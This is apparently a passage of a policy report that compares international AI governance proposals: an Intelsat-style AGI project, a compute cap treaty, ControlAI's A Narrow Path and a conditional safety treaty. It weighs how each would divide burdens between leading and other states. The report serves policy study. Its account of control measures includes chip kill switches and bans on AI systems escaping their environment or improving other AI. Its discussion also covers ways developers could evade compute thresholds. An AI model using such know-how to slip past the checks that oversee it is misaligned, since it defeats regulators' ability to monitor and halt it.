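| Eight other founding states together | 15% |
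| All states that obey the training limit and do not attack members | 10% |
| Later buyers, including companies, which get no vote | 23% |

The other founders would be Australia, Canada, Germany, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, South Korea and the United Kingdom. China could join later. The United States could take most decisions alone. Major decisions, such as when to deploy a model, would need two thirds of the votes and the agreement of two thirds of the founders. The founders would hold 67% of the votes, just enough to pass a major decision without any other state. No major decision could pass without the United States.

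Southland would share in the 10%. The eligible countries would split half of that equally, so if there were 180 of them, each would receive less than 0.03%, plus an amount based on population. The training limit is 10^27 FLOP, a thousand times MAGIC's, and a member could exceed it with the project's approval.

Forethought acknowledges that the plan "allows the US to entrench its dominance in AI" and defends this as necessary to get American consent. To stop the United States from seizing the project, all founders would have access to switches that shut down its data centres, half of which would be in the United States. Each founder would also hold an encrypted part of the finished model, and two thirds of them would have to agree before anyone could unlock it.

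The model for these terms is Intelsat, the international satellite organisation founded in 1964. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) recounts that the United States started with 60.1% of the votes and was guaranteed at least 50.5%, but needed another 12.5% from its partners for important decisions. The United States had secured this arrangement quickly by promising to renegotiate it, and the final agreement of 1973 capped its share at 40%.

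The AGI plan copies Intelsat's promise to negotiate permanent terms later, and sets a deadline of five years after AGI or 2045, whichever comes first. Intelsat's members could eventually build their own satellite systems, and domestic systems competed with it from the 1970s. Members of an AGI project would have less bargaining power when they renegotiated, because they would have been banned for years from building an alternative.

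## The 2023 compute cap treaty: one training limit for every state

Miotti and Wasil's draft Treaty on the Prohibition of Dangerous Artificial Intelligence keeps MAGIC's cap of 10^24 FLOP, which it calls the "Moratorium Threshold". It leaves out the consortium, so the treaty's members have no laboratory to share or govern.

Every rule in the treaty is uniform, and the table shows which states would feel each one most.

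| Article | What every party accepts | Who bears most of the weight |
| --- | --- | --- |
| I | Definitions | Nobody directly |
| II | A ban above 10^24 FLOP, regulation from 10^21, and a ban on human-level AI at any compute | States with large models, then states whose people use them |
| III and X | Yearly conferences in Geneva to review the thresholds and the treaty | All alike |
| IV | Emergency plans, with regular tests, for halting a training run or withdrawing a model | States that host training or run popular models |
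| V | Declaring large concentrations of AI hardware and allowing verification | States with many chips |
| VI | Negotiating an international agency | All alike |
| VII and IX | Good-faith promises on sharing benefits and ending an arms race | Leading states, if the promises have any force |
| VIII | A hotline, reports of dangerous AI, protection for whistleblowers | States with frontier companies |
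| XI | Freedom to regulate more strictly at home | Nobody |
| XII | Settling disputes by negotiation or other peaceful means | States too weak to press a complaint |
| XIII and XIV | Ratification, withdrawal and six official languages | All alike on paper |

### What the ban takes away

Article II requires each party to prohibit the development, deployment, transfer, possession and use of any model above the limit, for civilian or military purposes. By common estimates, GPT-3 took about 3 × 10^23 FLOP to train in 2020 and GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25, so the ban would have covered GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time. The article makes no exception for existing models and provides no compensation. For the first parties, the ban would start sixty days after the second ratification.

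American and Chinese companies would lose the most, but the ban on possession and use would also affect countries that never trained a large model. A hospital in Southland that rents a Northland model would have to stop using it. DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B are above the limit, and anyone can download them, so every government would have to outlaw the copies on its own universities' servers. The treaty has no article on how to check that the files had been deleted.

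Between 10^21 and 10^24 FLOP, developers and users would have to show that they follow appropriate safeguards, such as security requirements, risk assessments and outside audits. The lower figure, the Danger Threshold, is so low that one H100 running for a month would reach it. Scholefield and colleagues list higher starting points for regulation in other proposals: 10^23 FLOP for Bilge, 10^24 for Robert Trager and colleagues, and 10^25 for the campaign group PauseAI. With the threshold at 10^21, Southland would need a regulator for its own modest laboratories. That might cost it more, relative to its means, than the equivalent office would cost the United States, which already has government staff who test models.

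Article I also defines a FLOP too narrowly, counting only operations on 32-bit numbers. Developers now train most large models mainly with 16-bit or 8-bit numbers, which are less precise but faster to process. Read literally, the treaty would let a company train an enormous model and count only a small fraction of the computation. Negotiators could easily fix this, but if they did not, the cap would hardly constrain the leading states.

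### Who could change the limit

The parties would meet in Geneva at least once a year to review the Moratorium Threshold. Articles III and X let them discuss changes but set no majority for a decision, and the treaty has no amendment procedure. Article VI would let an international agency adjust both thresholds, but the parties promise only to negotiate its creation. Until the agency existed, a state could argue that it had never agreed to a new limit.

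The Non-Proliferation Treaty gives some states a veto over amendments. Under Article VIII of the *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, as published online by the UN's disarmament office (UNODA), an amendment needs a majority of all parties, including every nuclear-weapon state in the treaty and every party then on the board of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Miotti and Wasil give the United States and China no such veto. Non-leading states could outvote both of them on a lower cap if the Geneva conference decided by majority, but any state could block it if the conference decided by consensus.

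The agency could also lift the moratorium once it had compelling evidence that it could build human-level AI and superintelligence safely. The treaty does not specify whether companies could then resume as well. If they could, the United States would restart with most of the world's AI computing power, because the drawdown covers only models and no article requires anyone to give up chips.

### Inspection and enforcement

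Article V requires each party to declare the amount and location of its "large concentrations" of advanced hardware. When Wasil posted the draft on an online forum, a commenter pointed out that the draft never defines a large concentration. The definition of advanced hardware doesn't help much, since it covers any chip that can be used to build a system above the Danger Threshold, and one H100 can do that. MIRI's *Summary* of its later draft gives a figure of 16 H100-equivalents.

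In Article V, the parties accept that outsiders must be able to verify the declarations and detect secret sites, but they do not yet grant anyone access. They undertake to negotiate a protocol on independent evaluators in good faith, with no deadline. The Non-Proliferation Treaty set deadlines but was less even-handed. It required non-nuclear-weapon states to start negotiating inspection agreements with the IAEA within 180 days and to have them in force within eighteen months of starting, but it placed no such duty on the nuclear-weapon states. A working inspection system under Article V would place most of the inspectors in the United States, where most of the hardware is.

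Each party would have to enforce the rules at home, investigate credible threats, and report to the UN Security Council anyone suspected of developing or using highly dangerous AI. This gives the two leading states, the United States and China, an advantage not stated in the treaty, because as permanent members of the Council they can each veto its resolutions. France, Russia and the United Kingdom have the same power. Southland could report a secret training run in the United States, but the United States could block any sanctions.

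Southland also could not force the matter into court. Under Article XII, parties must consult and settle disputes by negotiation or other peaceful means "of the parties' choice", so arbitration needs the consent of both sides.

### Two ratifications to start, six months to leave

Any two states could bring Miotti and Wasil's treaty into force. If neither had large data centres, the treaty would bind nobody who trains large models. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, by contrast, needed ratification by the United States, the United Kingdom, the Soviet Union and forty other states.

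The low bar is also a risk for a leading state that joins early. If the United States ratified and China did not, American companies would have to switch off their best models while Chinese companies kept theirs. Each government would probably wait to ratify until the other was ready, which in practice gives both a blocking role that is not in the text.

A state that stayed out of the treaty would face little pressure to join. The treaty bans only the transfer of models above the cap, whereas MAGIC would restrict chip exports to non-members. Taiwan and the Netherlands could keep selling chips and chipmaking machines to anyone, which would spare them the cost of lost sales but leave non-members free to build large data centres. No article expressly covers a company that moves its training to a non-member state.

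The withdrawal clause closely follows the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). A party may leave if it decides that extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests, and it must say what those events are. The notice period is six months rather than the NPT's three. Every party has this right, but it is far more useful to a state that has kept its chips. If each ran at the speed of an H100, the 200,000 chips in xAI's Colossus could train a 10^26 FLOP model in about two weeks. Southland could leave on the same terms, but it would have to raise money for a data centre before it could train such a model.

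### The promise to share benefits

Article VII commits each party to collaborate in good faith on "effective measures" to distribute the benefits of safe AI globally. The duty is the same for countries that have benefits to give and countries that hope to receive them. The clause is a weaker reason to join because "globally" includes countries that never sign.

The older treaty is more specific. In the text that UNODA publishes, Article IV gives all parties the right to take part in exchanges of equipment and knowledge for peaceful nuclear energy. It also requires those "in a position to do so" to help develop such energy, especially in non-nuclear-weapon states. Article V promises these states any benefits of peaceful nuclear explosions, which engineers once hoped would dig canals and harbours. The price they pay for the explosive devices must be as low as possible and exclude research costs.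 These clauses do not set the amount of help, but they let a non-nuclear-weapon state identify who owes it.

A leading state could probably comply with Article VII by attending talks and making serious proposals. It would not have to transfer money, chips or access to a model until it had agreed to a further measure. It could reject a particular sum and still be acting in good faith, but that would be hard to argue if it refused all talks.

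The same forum commenter thought the clause might make certain countries less likely to agree, but was unsure. The commenter presumably meant the countries that would have to pay. As worded, the clause requires so little of them that this seems a weak reason to refuse, but a clause with real amounts in it would meet far more resistance. Even leading states might accept such a clause, because, as Scholefield and colleagues report, Claire Dennis and colleagues suggest that sharing AI resources could appeal to states that want a larger share of the world market.

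Scholefield and colleagues consider benefit-sharing and trade the most promising incentives for joining an AI agreement. They cite Steven Hoffman and colleagues, who found that treaties have worked better when they concerned trade or finance and had enforcement mechanisms. Trager and colleagues apply this in their plan, under which states certified as meeting international standards would restrict trade in AI products with uncertified ones. Southland's access to a market would then depend on its decision, whereas Article VII offers it the same vague prospect whether or not it signs.

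### The promise to end an arms race

Article IX is nearly a copy of Article VI of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Both require parties to pursue negotiations in good faith on effective measures to end an arms race. Article VI adds "at an early date" and extends the negotiations to nuclear disarmament and a treaty on general and complete disarmament. Miotti and Wasil omit all three and add the prevention of future AI arms races.

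On its own, Article IX of the AI treaty is weaker than Article VI of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, but non-leading states would depend on it less. Article VI contains the nuclear-weapon states' main promise about giving up their weapons. In the AI treaty, Article II already bans everyone from possessing the largest models, so a non-leading state would not have to wait for Article IX negotiations before a leading state switched its model off. The negotiations would matter for what the ban doesn't cover, such as the number of chips a state may hold. They could also cover research on algorithms. Article I defines "algorithmic improvement", but no later article restricts it, so a leading state could use its larger research staff to get better results from the same permitted amount of compute.

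Article VI of the Non-Proliferation Treaty is the nuclear version of this clause, and after half a century it is still unclear what negotiating in good faith requires. Roscini, in *On Certain Legal Issues Arising from Article VI of the Treaty*, calls it perhaps the treaty's most ambiguous provision and notes that the nuclear-weapon states resisted including any element of disarmament. *The Meaning of Article VI of the Treaty* also describes the nature and exact scope of its rights and obligations as uncertain. In a 1996 advisory opinion, the International Court of Justice read the article as a duty to conclude negotiations on nuclear disarmament, not merely to hold them, but all five nuclear-weapon states still have their weapons.

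The forum commenter asked what Article IX might entail. At a minimum, a leading state would have to take part in negotiations and be willing to consider other states' proposals. With no deadline or required result, it could do so for years without giving up any chips.

### The exempt laboratory, omitted here and included by Bilge

The commenter welcomed the absence of MAGIC from the treaty because they thought an international laboratory would be no safer than a company. They also argued that people can accept a rule that nobody may go past a certain point, even to cure cancer or protect national security, but would have much more trouble accepting an exception for a more responsible group whose results they can't control. Non-leading states have the most reason to object to such an exception, since they would have the least influence over the group.

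The treaty still leaves some room for an exempt laboratory. Article VI would make the future agency responsible for research on highly powerful AI, with the goal of learning to control it. The agency would probably have to train models above the cap to get compelling evidence that it can build superintelligence safely. Negotiators would have to decide whether to allow this, and could bring an exempt laboratory back into the plan at that stage.

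Bilge's 2023 blueprint, the Treaty on Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cooperation, includes a Joint AI Safety Laboratory from the start. As Scholefield and colleagues describe it, only this laboratory could develop models above 10^23 FLOP, and nobody could exceed 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP. The laboratory would also research AI safety, and the treaty would set up an International AI Safety and Cooperation Commission.

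For companies in the leading states, Bilge's limit is one tenth of the one Miotti and Wasil chose. Southland's laboratory, which has never used more than 10^22 FLOP, could still use ten times as much. The treaties differ more above the national limit. Miotti and Wasil's would make a model the size of GPT-4 illegal everywhere, while Bilge's would let the joint laboratory build one, just below the absolute ceiling. Southland's gain would then depend on whether its people could use that model.

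*Urging an International AI Treaty*, an open letter with similar components, calls for falling compute thresholds, a joint safety laboratory, a compliance commission, and access to safe AI models through APIs, the connections that let outside software use a model. The letter presents this access as a way to reduce the incentive to race, but it would also give a company in Southland a model it could use without first building a data centre.

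## A Narrow Path: national limits first, an international treaty second

*A Narrow Path*, ControlAI's 2024 plan, asks governments to start with their own laws, whereas the 2023 compute cap treaty would let a government wait until its rival was ready to ratify.

### Three phases and a twenty-year goal

In Phase 0, Safety, national governments would immediately create new institutions and laws. ControlAI expects that if they did this correctly, nobody could develop superintelligence for the next twenty years. In Phase 1, Stability, governments would together build an oversight system that could survive both rivalry between states and rogue development by a state or private group. In Phase 2, Flourishing, scientists would do most of the work, learning to measure intelligence and to engineer systems that are safe by design, so that people could later build much more powerful AI and stay in control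 of it.

Twenty years is ControlAI's estimate of how long the measures would hold. It gives companies no promise that they may resume in 2044.

The order is also less strict than the phases suggest. *Local Detours on a Narrow Path*, a critique focused on China, lists an international treaty agreement among the means of enforcing Phase 0, along with national agencies and oversight inside companies. Governments would presumably start negotiating common rules while still passing their own, then add the permanent institutions in Phase 1.

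### What a state would ban and license at home

ControlAI's *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, a brief for lawmakers in any country, gives the most readable account of the national part of the plan. It proposes turning the AI safety institutes that several governments have set up since 2023 into independent regulators with legal powers. The licensing thresholds below come from this brief.

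The regulator would enforce four bans on models of any size. No AI system may surpass human intelligence at general tasks. No developer may build or release a system without a safety case, meaning a robust argument that the system will not use its dangerous capabilities. Systems must not be able to escape the environment their developer sets, and the regulator could forbid access to outside networks even if the developer allowed it. AI systems must not improve or develop other AI systems.

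A developer that broke a ban could lose its licences, have its systems deleted and face prosecution. *A Narrow Path* goes further and would let regulators dissolve a company and auction its assets in extreme cases.

The brief also has a licensing system with three kinds of licence.

| Licence | Who needs it | Where it starts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Training | Developers planning a large training run | 10^25 FLOP |
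| Compute | Cloud providers and data centres | 10^17 operations a second, roughly 100 H100s |
| Application | Developers building on a licensed model | No size limit, but approval is automatic if the application adds no significant capability |

To get a training licence, a company would have to present a detailed plan for reducing risks, including how it would shut down a system that became too dangerous. Holders of a compute licence would track their hardware and check who their customers are. A national AI Safety Board, advised by scientists, would set the thresholds and could order a model or an application to shut down.

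Because each country has its own board, the same law could be applied differently in different countries. There is no agreed test for surpassing human intelligence at general tasks, and current models beat most people at some tasks while failing at others that people find easy. An American board and a Chinese board could both enforce the ban honestly and still disagree about which models it covers. A government that wanted to protect its companies could also appoint a board that favored a lenient test.

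### The dispute over AI that improves AI

The ban on AI systems improving other AI systems drew the most objections when ControlAI presented the plan online. One reader thought it addressed few dangers that the other bans missed, and predicted that it would be either too unpopular to pass or too weak to be useful. ControlAI replied that the ban covers only "found systems", which computers find by mathematical optimisation, rather than code that people write. It said the ban affects a very small part of all AI activity and leaves most harmless software alone.

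The reader answered that ChatGPT and nearly every other useful AI product are found systems, because training is a form of mathematical optimisation. This description of the technology seems right, but the ban restricts what these systems may work on, so a hospital could keep using a chatbot to draft letters. The burden would fall on AI developers, especially those that use their own models to write code or design experiments for the next model. Since these companies are mostly American and Chinese, a ban worded identically everywhere would take a working method away from the leading states and very little from Southland.

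### Which states have anything to license

Few countries have companies that would need a training licence. OpenAI would have needed one for GPT-4 in 2022. Meta reported using 3.8 × 10^25 operations to train its largest Llama 3.1 model, which anyone could already download when *A Narrow Path* came out. By common estimates, the French company Mistral had also passed the 10^25 threshold by then. In 2026 the flagship models of the large American companies are well above it, and each new one would need a licence. Passing the threshold would not by itself have stopped any of these models, because a company with an acceptable plan could go ahead.

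ControlAI's brief would require a training licence above 10^25 FLOP, a threshold that weighs more on companies that rely on large amounts of compute than on companies that have learned to do without it. By common estimates, the Chinese models DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2 each took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, and *Local Detours on a Narrow Path* cites both as catching up with much larger Western models. DeepSeek-R1 is also below the threshold. Under the brief, the developers of these three models could have trained them without applying for a licence, while American companies applied for theirs, though larger Chinese models may well cross the threshold. The compute cap treaty would have outlawed all three.

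The compute licence would affect many more states. At the price xAI paid for Colossus, about $35,000 per chip, a hundred chips cost about $3.5 million, which many universities and medium-sized cloud companies can afford. A data centre of that size would need almost eight years to reach the training threshold of 10^25 operations. The licence covers such sites because companies could combine several of them, and because regulators want to know where chips are and who rents them. China would have a lot of computing capacity to license, since Huawei's Horinger site is about 800 times over the limit.

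The compute licence also gives some power to countries that host foreign companies. If an American company built a data centre in the Gulf, the host government would issue the licence and could withdraw it.

Southland might administer only the application licence. A start-up there that adapts a Northland model for medical use might have to show that it has not made the model significantly more capable. The brief leaves open whether Southland's regulator would have to accept Northland's licence for the underlying model. If the regulator could refuse, Southland could keep the model out of its market but could not stop Northland from training it.

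### Twenty years of better algorithms

One reader of the plan thought its main weakness was that governments cannot easily block better algorithms by watching large data centres. This is a serious problem over a period as long as twenty years. If the compute needed for a given capability only halved each year, it would fall by a factor of about a million in that time. A model that needs 10^25 FLOP today would then need 10^19, which a single H100 could perform in about seven hours.

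Progress may well slow before then, especially if companies can't use AI to find the improvements. The board could also lower the training threshold every year. But as the threshold fell, companies, universities and eventually individuals would need licences in countries that had nothing to license at the start. In 2024, most of the burden would have fallen on the United States. By the end of the period, regulators everywhere might need to monitor ordinary computers, which would be much harder for a poor country's government than keeping a register of its few data centres.

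ControlAI's four bans address part of this problem because they also apply below the compute thresholds. A small model that could escape its environment would be illegal however little compute its developer had used. But the regulator would first have to find the model, without a licence application or a large electricity bill as evidence.

### Existing models, chips and data centres

The brief does not require any state or company to give up a model, chip or data centre for being too large. The training licence is for companies that intend to train a model, so they would not need one for a model they had already finished. Northland could therefore keep its 10^26 model and all its chips.

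Some of the brief's rules could still force companies to shut down existing systems. Its ban on systems without a safety case covers use as well as development. If regulators applied it to models already on the market, companies would have to justify or withdraw them. Miotti conceded in 2023 that experts did not know how to show that the most powerful systems were safe. A strict regulator could therefore force all large models off the market, while a lenient one might accept whatever evidence companies had. Regulators would face a similar choice in applying the ban on escape to AI agents, products that carry out tasks on other people's websites and computers.

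A data centre operator that could not get a compute licence would presumably have to shrink its site below 10^17 operations a second or close it. But a company that complied with the rules would not have to delete its models, because deletion is a penalty for breaking them.

On paper, the brief is a weaker answer to the entrenchment charge than the compute cap treaty, which also covers existing models. In practice, the difference depends on how strictly each national regulator interprets "safety case".

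### Acting before rivals do

In *The Direct Institutional Plan*, ControlAI asks leading states to act before their rivals accept the same limits. The plan calls on individual nations to implement the measures at home first and then build enough consensus and pressure for a treaty. It makes no exception for a country in a race with another.

If the United States passed the law and China did not, American companies would have to apply for licences, which might delay each large model by weeks or months. They would also have to stop using AI to improve AI, which could set them back much more if their Chinese competitors continued. The American government would have given up part of its lead without getting a Chinese commitment in exchange.

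The United States still has reasons to restrict its own companies before a treaty exists. If the builders of superintelligence would lose control of it, as ControlAI believes, an American laboratory endangers Americans as much as a Chinese one does, and Congress can stop only the American one directly. American companies are also closer to building it, on most measures, so restricting them removes the nearest danger. A country with more than 70% of the world's AI computing power can probably tolerate some delay. If its rival refuses to follow, it can repeal a national law much more easily than it could leave a treaty, and without giving another party a grievance. If negotiations begin, a government with working licences and registers already has records for inspectors to check.

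This case is weaker if the rival doesn't respond. If China kept going, American restraint would delay superintelligence only until Chinese companies caught up, and the danger ControlAI describes would then come from a country where Congress has no authority. American companies might also move their training to a country without the law. Congress could prevent further losses by repealing the law, but it could not recover the lost time. A government that shares ControlAI's view of the danger might accept these risks, but one that sees AI mainly as a source of economic and military strength would not. President Trump has said he is reluctant to add guardrails, which puts his administration closer to the second view.

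China would take a different risk by going first. It is already behind and has trouble buying advanced chips, so a pause would widen the gap. Its companies would lose less from the training licence, because some of their best models have used little compute, but they would lose as much as anyone from the ban on AI improving AI.

A non-leading state gives up little by acting first. Britain, for example, could adopt the whole brief without stopping any frontier training runs, unless an American company was training there. The states most likely to accept ControlAI's request are therefore those with the least frontier training to stop. ControlAI hopes their example will put pressure on the others, and later work linked to the group gives middle powers the leading role. So far, the leading states have not responded to such pressure by limiting their own companies.

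### The treaty and its research body

Phase 1 would add an International AI Safety Commission, an International AI Tribunal and a joint laboratory called GUARD, the Global Unit for AI Research and Development. Like MAGIC, GUARD would do work that the rules forbid to others. One reader called the plan a variant of the AI Manhattan Project proposals, with more attention to long-term stability between states and a ban on competitors.

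During Phase 0, a non-leading state such as Southland makes its own rules and can change them. Once GUARD exists, Southland has accepted that a laboratory elsewhere may do what its own scientists may not, and it needs something in return. Access to GUARD's models would help many more people than places on GUARD's staff, which would help only a few of Southland's scientists.

The reader also suggested that GUARD could raise money by selling stock and charging for subscriptions to its models. Industry might then resist the plan less. Southland could buy a subscription without owning a data centre, which is better than having no access. But investors in rich countries would buy most of the stock, and American funds would probably buy the most. If the stock carried votes, the United States could regain through the market some of the control its companies had given up by law.

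*A Narrow Path* also discusses controls built into AI chips, known as hardware-enabled mechanisms. Depending on the design, such a control could report how a customer uses a chip or stop the chip from running. This would help with emergency shutdowns. Under Phase 0, cloud companies would maintain procedures for halting a dangerous model, but a company that loses money by halting might hesitate. The same reader proposed giving the switch to the regulator, which built-in chip controls would make possible, and letting companies sue for damages if the regulator used it without need.

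They would also give whoever holds the keys power over every country that imports the chips. American companies design most of these chips and a Taiwanese company makes them, so without an international arrangement for the keys, Southland's hospitals might run on machines that a foreign government could turn off. China would have good reason to prefer its own chips. The safety benefit is real, but a non-leading state would be sensible to ask, before it signs, who can turn the chips off.

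### Four ways the plan could fail in China

Apart Research ran a policy sprint, a short research contest, in which participants looked for weaknesses in *A Narrow Path*. According to the Longterm Wiki, the sprint was part of a series meant to stress-test AI governance proposals. *Local Detours on a Narrow Path*, a paper from the sprint, focuses on China. It outlines how four assumptions behind the plan might fail there and supports each outline with cases from Chinese regulation.

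*Local Detours* first disputes the assumption that a regulator can be independent. In China's centralised system, national leaders, local governments and favoured companies can all put pressure on regulators. A regulator might begin by tolerating an under-reported training run and end up ignoring a project aimed at superintelligence. The paper cites the failure to regulate the power sector independently in the early 2000s and the cancelled stock market listing of the financial company Ant Group in 2020.

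The Ant case suggests only that the Chinese state can stop a powerful company quickly when its leaders want to. Regulators suspended one of the largest listings in history two days before trading was due to start. A regulator's independence may matter less for compliance than whether the leadership wants the treaty to work. Consistent with this, *Local Detours* recommends replacing the demand for independence with requirements for competence and outside verification, as in China's civil nuclear industry, which the IAEA inspects alongside two Chinese agencies under Party-led ministries.

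Local officials are another weak point, because they gain from growth and prestige and may protect a successful AI company from inspectors. During China's 2013 to 2017 campaign against air pollution, local governments in Hebei and Shandong under-reported emissions and disabled monitors. Their behaviour changed only when Beijing sent its own inspection teams. *Local Detours* suggests offering training and equipment to local authorities, which would also let an international body observe those authorities without openly accusing anyone. This is perhaps its most useful proposal, since it would work equally well in an American state competing for data centres.

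Companies might also evade the compute thresholds. *Local Detours* describes a laboratory that trains several models, each below the limit, on chips that regulators cannot easily trace, and then merges them into a much stronger system. It is uncertain whether merging would produce such a jump. A simpler method is to use more computing power when the model answers questions, which can improve the answers without adding to the training total. *Local Detours* acknowledges that companies anywhere could do these things but argues that China's fierce competition and weaker legal liability make them more likely there. It proposes that developers keep records from which inspectors can reconstruct a training run, and suggests that the Communist Party committees inside technology companies could help with enforcement.

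The last and most important objection in *Local Detours* concerns national incentives. A state that depends on foreign chips has a strong reason to keep its promises, because its suppliers can cut it off. China will have less to lose by breaking the agreement as it learns to make its own advanced chips. The same reasoning applies to the United States, which *Local Detours* treats as already self-sufficient, although American companies still depend on Taiwan for manufacturing. *A Narrow Path* does not deal with defecting states until Phase 1, which *Local Detours* argues is too late. It proposes offering incentives from the beginning, such as access to advanced chips with built-in controls, senior roles in GUARD, exclusive use of the best safety-tested models and an early promise to share the profits of AGI. Sanctions and trade restrictions would penalize states that stay out.

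If this is right, the plan would apply the same rule to every state but would bind most firmly those with the least to restrict. Southland would have to comply because it could not replace imported chips, while each leading state could leave more easily as its own chip industry grew.

The exercise is limited because it relies on precedents from other industries, some of which also show the Chinese government enforcing rules successfully, and because it does not examine the United States in the same way. *Local Detours* itself says that the United States and its leading laboratories may now be the bigger obstacle, and warns that calling China unwilling could become a self-fulfilling prophecy. ControlAI seems not to have published a reply.

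### The campaign in 2026

ControlAI still campaigns on the principles of *A Narrow Path*. Its *Designing the DIP*, which was online in March 2026, presents the Direct Institutional Plan as the way to apply them and criticises existing plans as incomplete, secretive, slow and undemocratic. The campaign asks citizens and organisations to argue for the principles to lawmakers, civil servants and the media in their own countries. It began in Britain, and ControlAI has since been extending it.

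An international agreement remains the eventual aim, but the brief that lawmakers receive covers only the national measures (the four bans, the three licences and the new regulator). It does not mention GUARD or any other treaty institution, and it has no clause that would delay the limits until another country had adopted them.

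## The Conditional AI Safety Treaty: a halt that starts only when risk is judged too high

The Conditional AI Safety Treaty would let companies keep training larger models under supervision, and governments would stop them only once public experts judged the risk unacceptable. ControlAI, by contrast, wants governments to restrict AI companies now. The Existential Risk Observatory first proposed the conditional treaty in *Time* in November 2024. The proposal built on the "if-then commitments" that Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and others had recommended in *Science* that year, which take effect only if an AI system shows a specified dangerous ability. Scholefield and colleagues published more detailed terms in March 2025.

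### From compute threshold to halt

The treaty applies to developers who train a model above a compute threshold. Scholefield and colleagues give no figure, but leave the AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models, to set and revise the threshold and perhaps add other measures. Crossing the threshold doesn't by itself stop training. A run of 10^25 FLOP would be illegal under the 2023 compute cap treaty, but here it would at most lead to an audit.

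The auditors would start while the model was still in development and return at intervals the institutes approve. Public evaluators would get "grey-box" or "white-box" access, so they could examine some or all of the model's inner workings. Accredited private firms could check the developer's security and its procedures for managing risk. Cloud companies would report how much compute their customers use.

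The institutes would then have to be convinced that the model did not pose an unacceptable risk, and could ask the developer for a safety case. If they found the risk unacceptable, member governments would have to make sure that development paused. Other states would check this through customs data, remote monitoring of data centres and inspections, including challenge inspections. Scholefield and colleagues suggest that an international body might carry out the inspections to reduce suspicion.

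The treaty would ideally cover military as well as civilian models, and would need the United States and China as members. It has no exempt laboratory like MAGIC or GUARD, so neither country could continue a halted project by moving it into a joint institution.

### How the article and the paper differ

| | Time article, November 2024 | Scholefield and colleagues, March 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- |
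| What brings a developer under oversight | Not specified | A compute threshold set by the institutes |
| Which risks can cause a halt | Loss of control over AI | Loss of control, other malfunctions and malicious use |
| What stops | Any potentially unsafe training in the member states | Development of the model in question |
| What a developer has to show | A risk of losing control below, for example, 0.002% a year | Enough to convince the institutes, possibly with a safety case |

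The article and the paper differ on what has to stop, and this difference matters most for how the burden is divided. In the article, every member halts its unsafe training once AI in general gets too close to the danger line. The institutes in the paper judge one model at a time, so the leading company could be paused while rivals with weaker models continue until they reach the same point.

The two versions also use different nuclear comparisons. Time describes 0.002% a year, or one chance in 50,000, as the risk that society accepts from nuclear reactors. Scholefield and colleagues cite an American regulatory goal of less than one in 10,000 a year for damage to a reactor core, a limit five times as high. Neither number helps much yet, because nobody knows how to measure the chance of losing control of an AI system that precisely. Scholefield and colleagues quote the UK institute's view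 that evaluations cannot certify a system as safe.

The treaty's effect therefore depends largely on who bears the burden of proof, as with ControlAI's safety cases. It would work like an ordinary cap from the first day if developers must prove that the risk is tiny, but companies could continue for much longer if the institutes must prove that a model is dangerous. The paper's wording supports both readings, since the institutes "should be convinced" that the risk is acceptable, but governments must pause a model only if the institutes "determine" that it is not. The paper does not cover cases in which an institute can't tell whether the risk is acceptable.

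Such cases would be common. Scholefield and colleagues cite Luca Righetti's argument that a model that fails a test for a dangerous ability is probably safe in that respect, but one that passes is not necessarily dangerous. A model may answer biology questions well but be no help to an amateur trying to make a weapon. Righetti recommends tests that would settle the matter for policymakers, such as a randomised trial of whether non-experts could build a bioweapon with the model's help. Such trials take time, and the paper does not provide for training to stop while they run.

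### Who reaches the danger line first

A state bears the burden of the halt only if one of its developers reaches the level of risk that triggers it. Suppose that with this year's methods it takes 10^27 FLOP to train a model that the institutes would judge too dangerous. Northland, which has already used 10^26 FLOP, could reach that level with its next model. Southland's laboratory, which has used 10^22, would need either 100,000 times as much compute or better algorithms. If the compute required halved every year and Southland's compute never grew, its laboratory would reach that level in about seventeen years.

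Southland might never have to halt. If researchers learned to control such systems in the meantime, its laboratory could use their methods and continue without stopping. Northland would have borne the burden of the delay and probably funded most of the research.

The burden before a halt is divided similarly. American and Chinese companies would face nearly all the audits if the institutes copied the European Union's threshold of 10^25 FLOP. With Bilge's threshold of 10^23 FLOP, universities and smaller companies in many more countries would need audits too. The institutes would also have to revise the threshold as algorithms improved, perhaps every couple of months, as Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler suggest in work that Scholefield and colleagues cite.

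The entrenchment charge is partly valid here, mainly for the period before the halt. Until then, Northland may increase its lead as fast as it likes. Once the halt begins, Northland has to stay at the limit while others catch up, so a long halt is better for Southland than a short one. Neither version includes a drawdown, and according to a 2024 article in Time, the treaty would leave all existing AI unaffected.

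Southland gets little else for signing, since the paper's recommended provisions include neither trade nor benefit-sharing, the incentives its review rated highest. *New AI safety treaty paper out!* (Barten, 2025), a summary by a co-author, says the work so far does not cover extreme inequality or mass unemployment, and mentions a framework convention as a possible way to deal with them later. Southland may not be left alone if it stays out, however. According to Time, once the most powerful nations had signed, they would have an interest in ensuring that nobody built uncontrollable AI elsewhere, though the article does not explain how they would do it.

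### The institutes that would judge

Ten governments, counting the European Union as one, belong to the network that would presumably provide the judges. They founded it in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. The UK government announced in *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* (2025) that the network had become the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as coordinator. Several of the national bodies have also changed their names, and fewer of the names now include "safety".

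| State or bloc | Body | In the network |
| --- | --- | --- |
| United States | Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) | Yes |
| United Kingdom | AI Security Institute | Yes, as coordinator |
| Canada | Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute | Yes |
| France | National Institute for AI Evaluation and Security (INESIA) | Yes |
| Singapore | Singapore AI Safety Institute | Yes |
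| Australia, European Union, Japan, Kenya, South Korea | An institute or similar body | Yes |
| China | No official institute as of early 2025 | No |

The network's work is technical. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes a meeting in Seoul that coincided with the network's first guidance document, which covers topics including choosing benchmarks, getting a model to show its full abilities and keeping proper logs. This would be useful groundwork for a treaty, because institutes that test in the same way can compare results. But the network only issues advice and has no power to stop a training run.

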